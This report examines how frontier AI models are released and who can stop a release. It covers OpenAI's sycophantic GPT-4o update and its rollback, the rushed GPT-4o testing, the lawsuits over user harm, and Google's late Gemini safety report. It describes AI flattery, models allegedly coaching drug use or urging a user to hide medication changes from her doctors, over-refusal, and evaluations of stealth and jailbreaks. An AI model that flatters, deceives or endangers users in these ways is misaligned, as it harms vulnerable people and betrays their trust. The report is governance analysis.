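# Safety research, commercial pressure and public authority in the release of frontier AI models

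## How a frontier AI model gets released, and who can stop it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A company releases (or deploys) a model when it makes it available outside the company, whether to everyone or to a few selected customers. Release brings in money that helps pay for the next model. It also gives users access to the model's capabilities, which may include helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.

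The same companies employ many of the people who study those dangers, and they mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. They rely on judgement as much as on measurement. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors when it filed to go public in October 2026 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

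### From training to release

Engineers first train a new model on huge quantities of text, code and images, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts such material well. They then use worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks to train it to answer questions and carry out jobs. Safety staff usually take part in this second round, because this is when the model learns to refuse certain requests.

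Before a model is released, the company's staff test it, write software with it and use it in their own research. The danger also begins before release, since a model that can break into computers can do so from inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety frameworks, which tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could open up pathways to severe harm that did not exist before, so OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

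The tests come next, though in practice they overlap with training and internal use. Capability tests measure what a model could do for a determined person, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software or talking a novice through growing a pathogen. Behaviour tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, set a fixed order: a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one, a decision about capability, and then the safeguards to match. To clear a model after the comprehensive assessment, staff had to write a report arguing that it was far enough below the danger threshold, and an absence of alarming results was not supposed to be enough.

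If the tests turn up something worrying, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, monitor accounts, or limit access. At OpenAI, "platform safety teams" do part of this work. According to the company's update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025), these teams define usage policies, monitor how the models behave in production, act against violations and pass on what they learn to the safety teams upstream.

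The company also writes a system card (some firms call it a model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This is often the main evidence outsiders have on whether the release was reasonable. Its value as evidence is limited because the developer chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results. The company also normally publishes it with the model or afterwards, too late to affect the release decision.

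Once its leadership has decided to release a model, a company often does so in stages, first to a few trusted testers or customers and later to paying users in general. This lets it learn from a small group and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do that only while it controls the computers running the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it.

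### Who can say no

Safety staff are involved in nearly every one of these steps, but under OpenAI's published rules their role is advisory. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. Leadership can reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

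Anthropic's older rules differed a little on paper, because they gave someone responsible for safety a part in the decision itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether a model was safely below a threshold. It is hard to know from outside whether that officer could have held out against the chief executive. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

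In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that text with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as a "voluntary framework", and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Two months later, a revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic describes as financially disinterested, the power to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. These powers help the trust get information but do not by themselves hold up a release.

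Both frameworks depend on terms that someone has to interpret. OpenAI's promise about High-level models amounts to a ban unless the safeguards are judged to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company's leadership makes that judgment and can also rewrite the framework. Safety advice is still useful because an executive who overrules a written warning risks trouble with staff, courts and the press, and safety researchers can resign in public. But these pressures only make a bad decision riskier for those who make it, and they depend on people being willing to speak up.

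### Safety work and revenue

Some safety work also makes the product better, so safety and sales staff are not always at odds. OpenAI counts work on systems that "consistently follow human intent" as safety research, and a business that pays for a coding assistant also wants it to follow intent, by fixing the bug and leaving the other files alone. An AI company needs no outside pressure to do this work, because its customers already pay for the result.

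The overlap between safety and general capability makes progress in safety hard to judge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) with their general capability. Many of the safety scores correlated with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get higher safety scores and announce an advance in safety without having done any safety research, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. They would reserve the name "AI safety" for research goals that can be measured separately from general progress in capability.

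Still, if a more capable model gives fewer false answers, its users are better off whatever the cause. The finding matters more for the question of whether models will become safer without separate effort as they become more capable, and a correlation across the models of 2024 cannot settle that for the ones on sale now. Anthropic has since warned investors in its 2026 filing that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them in time, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. This would be much less of a worry if more capable models were reliably safer.

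Safety work can also reassure buyers and regulators. A hospital choosing a model wants to know that it will not leak patient records, and a legislator wants some sign that the industry is managing the risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning in its filing that a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI, even a competitor's, could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation. This gives companies a commercial motive for care, but a limited one. If one company's accident hurts all of them, each company's spending on safety partly protects its rivals, so each has a reason to spend less than the industry as a whole would want.

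Some safety work only costs the company money, and safety staff and the business side disagree mostly over this kind of work. Each extra month of testing delays sales of the new model by a month. Filters use computing power that could serve customers. A filter strict enough to block questions about making a virus more dangerous will also block some vaccine researchers, who may switch to a company with a looser filter.

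Observers disagree about how much of this cost Anthropic is ready to bear. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, states that as a public benefit corporation the company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was nonetheless "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, complains instead that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. It also concludes that Anthropic would not slow its pace unless the rest of the industry did. Hsu and Mowshowitz could both be right,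 since a company may intend to make sacrifices but prefer not to dwell on them in front of shareholders.

### What a delay would cost

AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company is growing quickly, its run rate will be far above the revenue it has booked. Anthropic disclosed an unaudited run rate of about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The latest figure for OpenAI, also unaudited, is $50 billion at the end of November. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets,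 WSJ reports*.

An earlier estimate of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was much higher, near $70 billion. It came from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios report that also relied on unnamed sources. The lower figure looks better supported. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in a November interview that the company had ended the third quarter close to $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed source, put revenue for the whole quarter at $10 billion, a pace of $40 billion a year. Growth within the quarter could fairly easily lift the final month to a pace of $50 billion, but $70 billion would require very steep growth.

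The same check works for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion from the company's unaudited accounts. Four such quarters would total nearly $68 billion. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the exact gap between their figures is not very reliable.

When a company delays a release, its older models keep selling, but its revenue grows more slowly and some customers may leave for a rival's newer model. OpenAI's autumn gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake. Its sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September and then stalled, which the Journal's sources attributed largely to the lackluster debut of the model's successor, GPT-6.2. The November run rate was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook, which works out to a shortfall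 of roughly $12 billion a year. GPT-6.2 was released and disappointed buyers, so holding a model back for safety reasons could reduce revenue by less or more than this, but executives weighing a delay will have sums of this order in mind.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have large spending commitments. Anthropic's come to about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, and OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Much of this falls due whether or not a new model ships, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. But OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, and Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, before a share offering that raised $81 billion. Either company could probably survive holding one model back for a few months, and each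 is more afraid of falling behind the other.

### What a public authority can do

Everyone with a say in the decision so far works for the company or sits on a body within its structure. A public authority can have three degrees of power over a release: to be informed, to set conditions, and to block or recall. Debates about "oversight" often fail to distinguish between them.

An authority with a right to be informed learns about a model's risks but leaves the release decision to the company. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is largely a law of this kind. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with that law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Information can change a company's behaviour even when the authority has no power to act on it, because a customer or journalist who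 knows about a bad test result can put pressure on the company. If a report arrives on release day, though, nobody has a chance to object beforehand.

An authority that can set conditions may require an outside test, a particular safeguard or a limit on which customers can have the model, either before or during a release. Setting conditions takes more expertise, since officials must be able to tell a good test from a poor one. In practice it can also amount to banning a release, if no company can meet the conditions.

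The strongest power is the power to block or recall a model, which the US government used in 2026 to stop Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Blocking a model before release spares customers from building their work around it. A recall comes after they have done so, and it succeeds only if the company still controls every copy. Both require someone to find the danger first, and the people best placed to find it are usually the company's own safety staff, who see the model before any official does.

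## GPT-4o: a hurried launch and a withdrawn update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Two decisions about the model drew heavy criticism. OpenAI compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week before the launch, and in April 2025 it released an update that some of its testers distrusted, then withdrew it within days. Outsiders can follow most of the argument inside the company because OpenAI published an account of the second decision and more than 40 current and former employees talked to reporters. OpenAI's safety researchers were already in dispute with its leaders over computing power before the launch.

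### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem within four years and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and product teams want it as much as researchers do.

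Less than a year later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20 percent. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. Five of these people said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. Another said the shortage dated from the start. The sources also said that only Sutskever had been influential enough in the company to argue successfully for the team's share.

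Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes. But they wanted it to rely much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

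Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how the promise is interpreted. The 20 percent applied to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company could spread it over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether that meant an even 5 percent a year or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of it at the end. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. OpenAI said it would, and described the pledge as covering safety-related research over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post reproduced by NDTV (2024), Altman applied it to safety efforts "across the entire company".

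In its original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the whole 20 percent to Superalignment. But it promised the computing power for one problem, controlling superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could count that existing work too. Without figures on how OpenAI divided its chips, nobody outside the company can check whether it kept even the looser promise.

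### One week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal carried in July 2024, some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources.

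OpenAI had a better defence than that quotation suggests. A representative of the preparedness team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. Knowing that time would be short, he had agreed with the company's leaders in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed the process and lined up human evaluators in several cities. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and pointed out that it had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. The employees who complained had also expected the model to pass.

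So the Post's report is weak evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous in the ways the framework covers, but better evidence about whether safety testing or the launch schedule took priority. The fallback plan gave the public some protection, but it also protected the launch date. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was warned that it would have little time to study the results. That might be enough time for unsurprising results, but an unexpected one can take weeks to understand. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

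The Post did not explain why the date was so firm. Plaintiffs who later sued OpenAI allege, but have yet to prove, that Altman ordered the launch for 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its Gemini model the next day, and that this cut months of planned testing to a week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) summarises the allegation.

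Three weeks after the launch, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that current and former employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board and to regulators, and to tolerate public disclosure if such channels failed. Ordinary whistleblower law would not do, they argued, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks they worried about. (Later state laws have begun to address this.)

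The signatories had reason to worry, because OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement terms unless they bound both the company and the employee. It had also formed a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter appeared, though VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members already sat on the board. None of these steps gave anyone outside OpenAI a say over a launch, though Altman did announce that the company was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next major model.

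### How the April 2025 update got through

By the following spring, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers retrain the model with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like that sort of answer. Engineers choose how much weight to give each signal, and giving more to one leaves less for the rest.

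For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. People like hearing that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings will tend to learn to agree with them. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

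The engineers built many versions and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Offline tests, which put a fixed set of questions to a model before any user sees it, generally gave good results. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving new versions to a small number of users and comparing how they reacted. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither they nor OpenAI gave the size of the gain.

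Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and thought something was off. The two accounts differ on how clearly the team said so. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt wrong, and the reporters describe a chatbot that pushed to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem among themselves but nobody raised it by name in the formal review. If the Times's sources are right, though, OpenAI overrode a fairly specific warning.

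In either case, the testers had no score to support their concerns, because OpenAI's launch process did not include a sycophancy test. This was despite the fact that OpenAI's own published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account identifies the person who made it.

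The gain in use understandably outweighed testers' concerns. Staff could measure it, and ChatGPT's product managers followed it closely, but nobody had estimated how many people an over-agreeable chatbot would harm, or how badly. OpenAI's rules added to this imbalance. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Tests for deception and false answers served mainly to track progress. A tester who disliked the model's manner had no threshold to point to and could only try to persuade people.

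The decision had some justification. Testers are sometimes wrong, and a company that stopped every update that made a few specialists uneasy would release very little. The A/B test also included many real users, far more people than the few employees who did the vibe check.

But the two findings did not really conflict. The testers complained that HH tried too hard to please. If they were right, users would probably like it, at least for a while, so the good A/B result was no evidence against them. The test was also a poor check for this fault because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new training signal had taught the model to do well on those ratings.

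The return rate had a similar weakness. OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, remembers this as controversial among the researchers. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended it to the Times, saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." That must often be true, but when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but a rising return rate can include people who are getting worse.

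### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality." Almost at once, users began complaining about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

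Outsiders did change the outcome in this case, but they were customers with no authority over OpenAI, and they could act only once they had the model. The fault was also easy to spot. Subtler flattery might have lasted much longer, and arguably it did. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which hundreds of millions of people used each day. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing measurable gains in mathematics, science and coding, so within days of the mistake the company again accepted a fault it had no measure for.

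### The new rules and what followed

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI announced changes to its launch rules. Its safety review would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. On paper, these rules would have given the April testers a much stronger case.

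GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory behind the earlier study also found a significant improvement. In its own analysis after the launch, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would amount to about 560,000 people.

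It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept to its new rule about launches. The Times investigation describes no case after April in which the company stopped a popular launch on a tester's word, and a safer model can come from better training alone. Meanwhile, in October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The memo is not evidence that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to meet that goal, but the company was pursuing much the same metric that had helped get HH released. In 2026 OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its behaviour, but in that case staff had test results to support the decision. No public case has clearly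 tested the harder part of the promise, which was to block a launch when the only evidence is an expert's unease.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In response to their strong protests, the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. In October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again, and that users could soon choose its personality.

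OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. The #keep4o campaign called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies. Outside developers kept their access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

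This is imperfect evidence about safety decisions, because OpenAI did not present either removal mainly as a safety measure. Still, customers pushed OpenAI to bring back a model that was more sycophantic than its replacement. In October, two months after its return, independent testers found it was also less safe, and it stayed on sale until the following February. Some of the commercial pressure came from the users most attached to the model, rather than from executives and investors, as people usually expect. Those users may have included some of the people the model put at risk.

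### The lawsuits

Court cases over GPT-4o's effects on users began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency, according to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has safeguards such as referrals to helplines, but acknowledged that these can become less reliable in long conversations. By November the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases like these cannot show whether the chatbot caused the crisis.

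HH was live for only a few days, and several of the best-known suits concern deaths months later, so they are about GPT-4o more generally. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19 in May 2025, allege that the model coached him on combining drugs and that OpenAI skipped necessary safety testing to keep up with Google. They also cite a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the version involved was no longer available.

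Another suit bears directly on OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back after removing it, because the alleged harm came after the model's return. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model. OpenAI again noted that it had discontinued the model.

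The litigation has grown quickly. At least 18 related cases were before a coordinated California proceeding in June 2026, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 on 1 December. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. The judge ruled that the suit could proceed alongside a state court suit over his mother's death, but did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) treated whether the law can hold the company responsible as an open question.

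Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. The states claim that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, failed to protect children and created a public nuisance, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet upheld these claims. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of weakening safeguards for the sake of revenue. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

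A damages award would put a dollar figure on a kind of harm that nobody at OpenAI had a figure for in April 2025, and executives might then give more weight to a tester's unease. The states are also asking judges to order changes in how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young users. Such orders would in effect set conditions on a product already in use, more than two years after GPT-4o's launch.

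## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok: release before the safety report

Google drew criticism in March 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published no account of its safety tests for three weeks. It had promised governments such reports. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did much the same with Grok 4 that July.

### What the companies had promised

Google and several other companies made the first of these promises at the White House in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), they agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope." Each report should cover the model's safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be responsible. It should also cover the model's main limitations, its effects on society and the results of deliberate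 attempts to make it misbehave.

A model is "within scope" of the commitments only if it is more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. That could mean the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier on the day of release. OpenAI relied on something like the second reading in April 2025. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. On the first reading, GPT-4.1 would almost certainly have needed a report.

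Google could hardly deny that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model after advertising it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The model did trail Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one well-known coding test, but Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that it was almost certainly in scope.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul, and the UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had signed, including Google and xAI. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also agreed to be open about how they did so, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Finally, they agreed to explain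 "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in the assessment. This last promise is quite weak because it requires a company to disclose whether outsiders took part, but not to involve any.

Neither text sets a deadline for a report or defines "release" or "deployment", so Google could argue that a report published three weeks late still met the commitments. That argument fits the wording of the commitments better than their purpose, because the White House text includes publishing test results in the duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them.

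### The missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In the Gemini app, it was at first available only to subscribers, who paid $19.99 a month in the United States, but on 29 March Google began offering it to free users too, according to 9to5Google. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming."

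Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) devotes about two of its seven pages to safety. It compares the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests. The new model did better on the three that measured how often a model broke Google's content rules. Google listed the main safety limitations as a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a sometimes "preachy" tone. It said it had tested for dangerous capabilities under its safety framework, but gave no results and promised a separate report soon.

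Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He was right about the most important part, since the card covered Gemini's tendency to be preachy but not whether it could help someone break into a computer network.

Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after release, in a 17-page update to the model card, according to TIME. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. Google's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but it reached no critical level. Google concluded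 that models might reach the critical level for cyberattacks in the foreseeable future, and it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

The individual results were mixed. In one set of hacking challenges, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges and 10 of 13 medium ones, but only 1 of 13 hard ones. In tests relevant to deceptive behaviour, it solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on situational awareness. On biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google judged that the model gave more detailed answers than earlier models but did not consistently get users past the hardest stages.

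These findings suggest that the release was not reckless, at least by Google's own measures. But the cyber result was a warning, and the public learned of it more than a month late. Other companies and security staff could have used that time to prepare.

The update also showed that some of the earlier numbers were unreliable. In the April card, Google reported that the model broke its rules on image questions 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the update, about two weeks later, the improvement for the same model was only 0.8 points, while the improvement on text questions had grown from 3.6 points to 7. Google explained that it had improved its tests. That is a good reason to revise the figures, but it also means that anyone who had used the first card to compare Gemini with a rival would have had to redo the comparison.

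### Had Google finished testing?

Bankston offered two explanations for the thin first model card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before it released the model, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. The first would be much more serious, because it would mean the people deciding on the release didn't have the results either.

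Google's statements give the first explanation some support. A Google spokesperson, describing the testing before release, mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", neither of which is Google's category for dangerous-capability tests. The April card listed dangerous-capability tests among the work done "prior to release", but in the May version Google dropped those words and described the tests in a separate section without dating them. Google also wrote there that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

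That last sentence makes sense under Google's framework, which sets alert thresholds low enough that if one model stays below them, the company can assume that models built before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical levels. A company following this rule could release a new model based on its predecessor's results. The assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it depends on capabilities rising fairly smoothly. If they jump unexpectedly, a company relying on this assumption will find out only after users have the model.

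This evidence doesn't prove that Google released the model before testing it. An editor may have changed the wording only to tidy it, and the spokesperson may have been imprecise. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates of the tests.

According to both versions of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results of the assurance tests and "made release decisions." Staff outside the development team run these tests to assess how a model behaves. On paper, the council has more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The card does not name the council's members or explain what would lead them to refuse a release.

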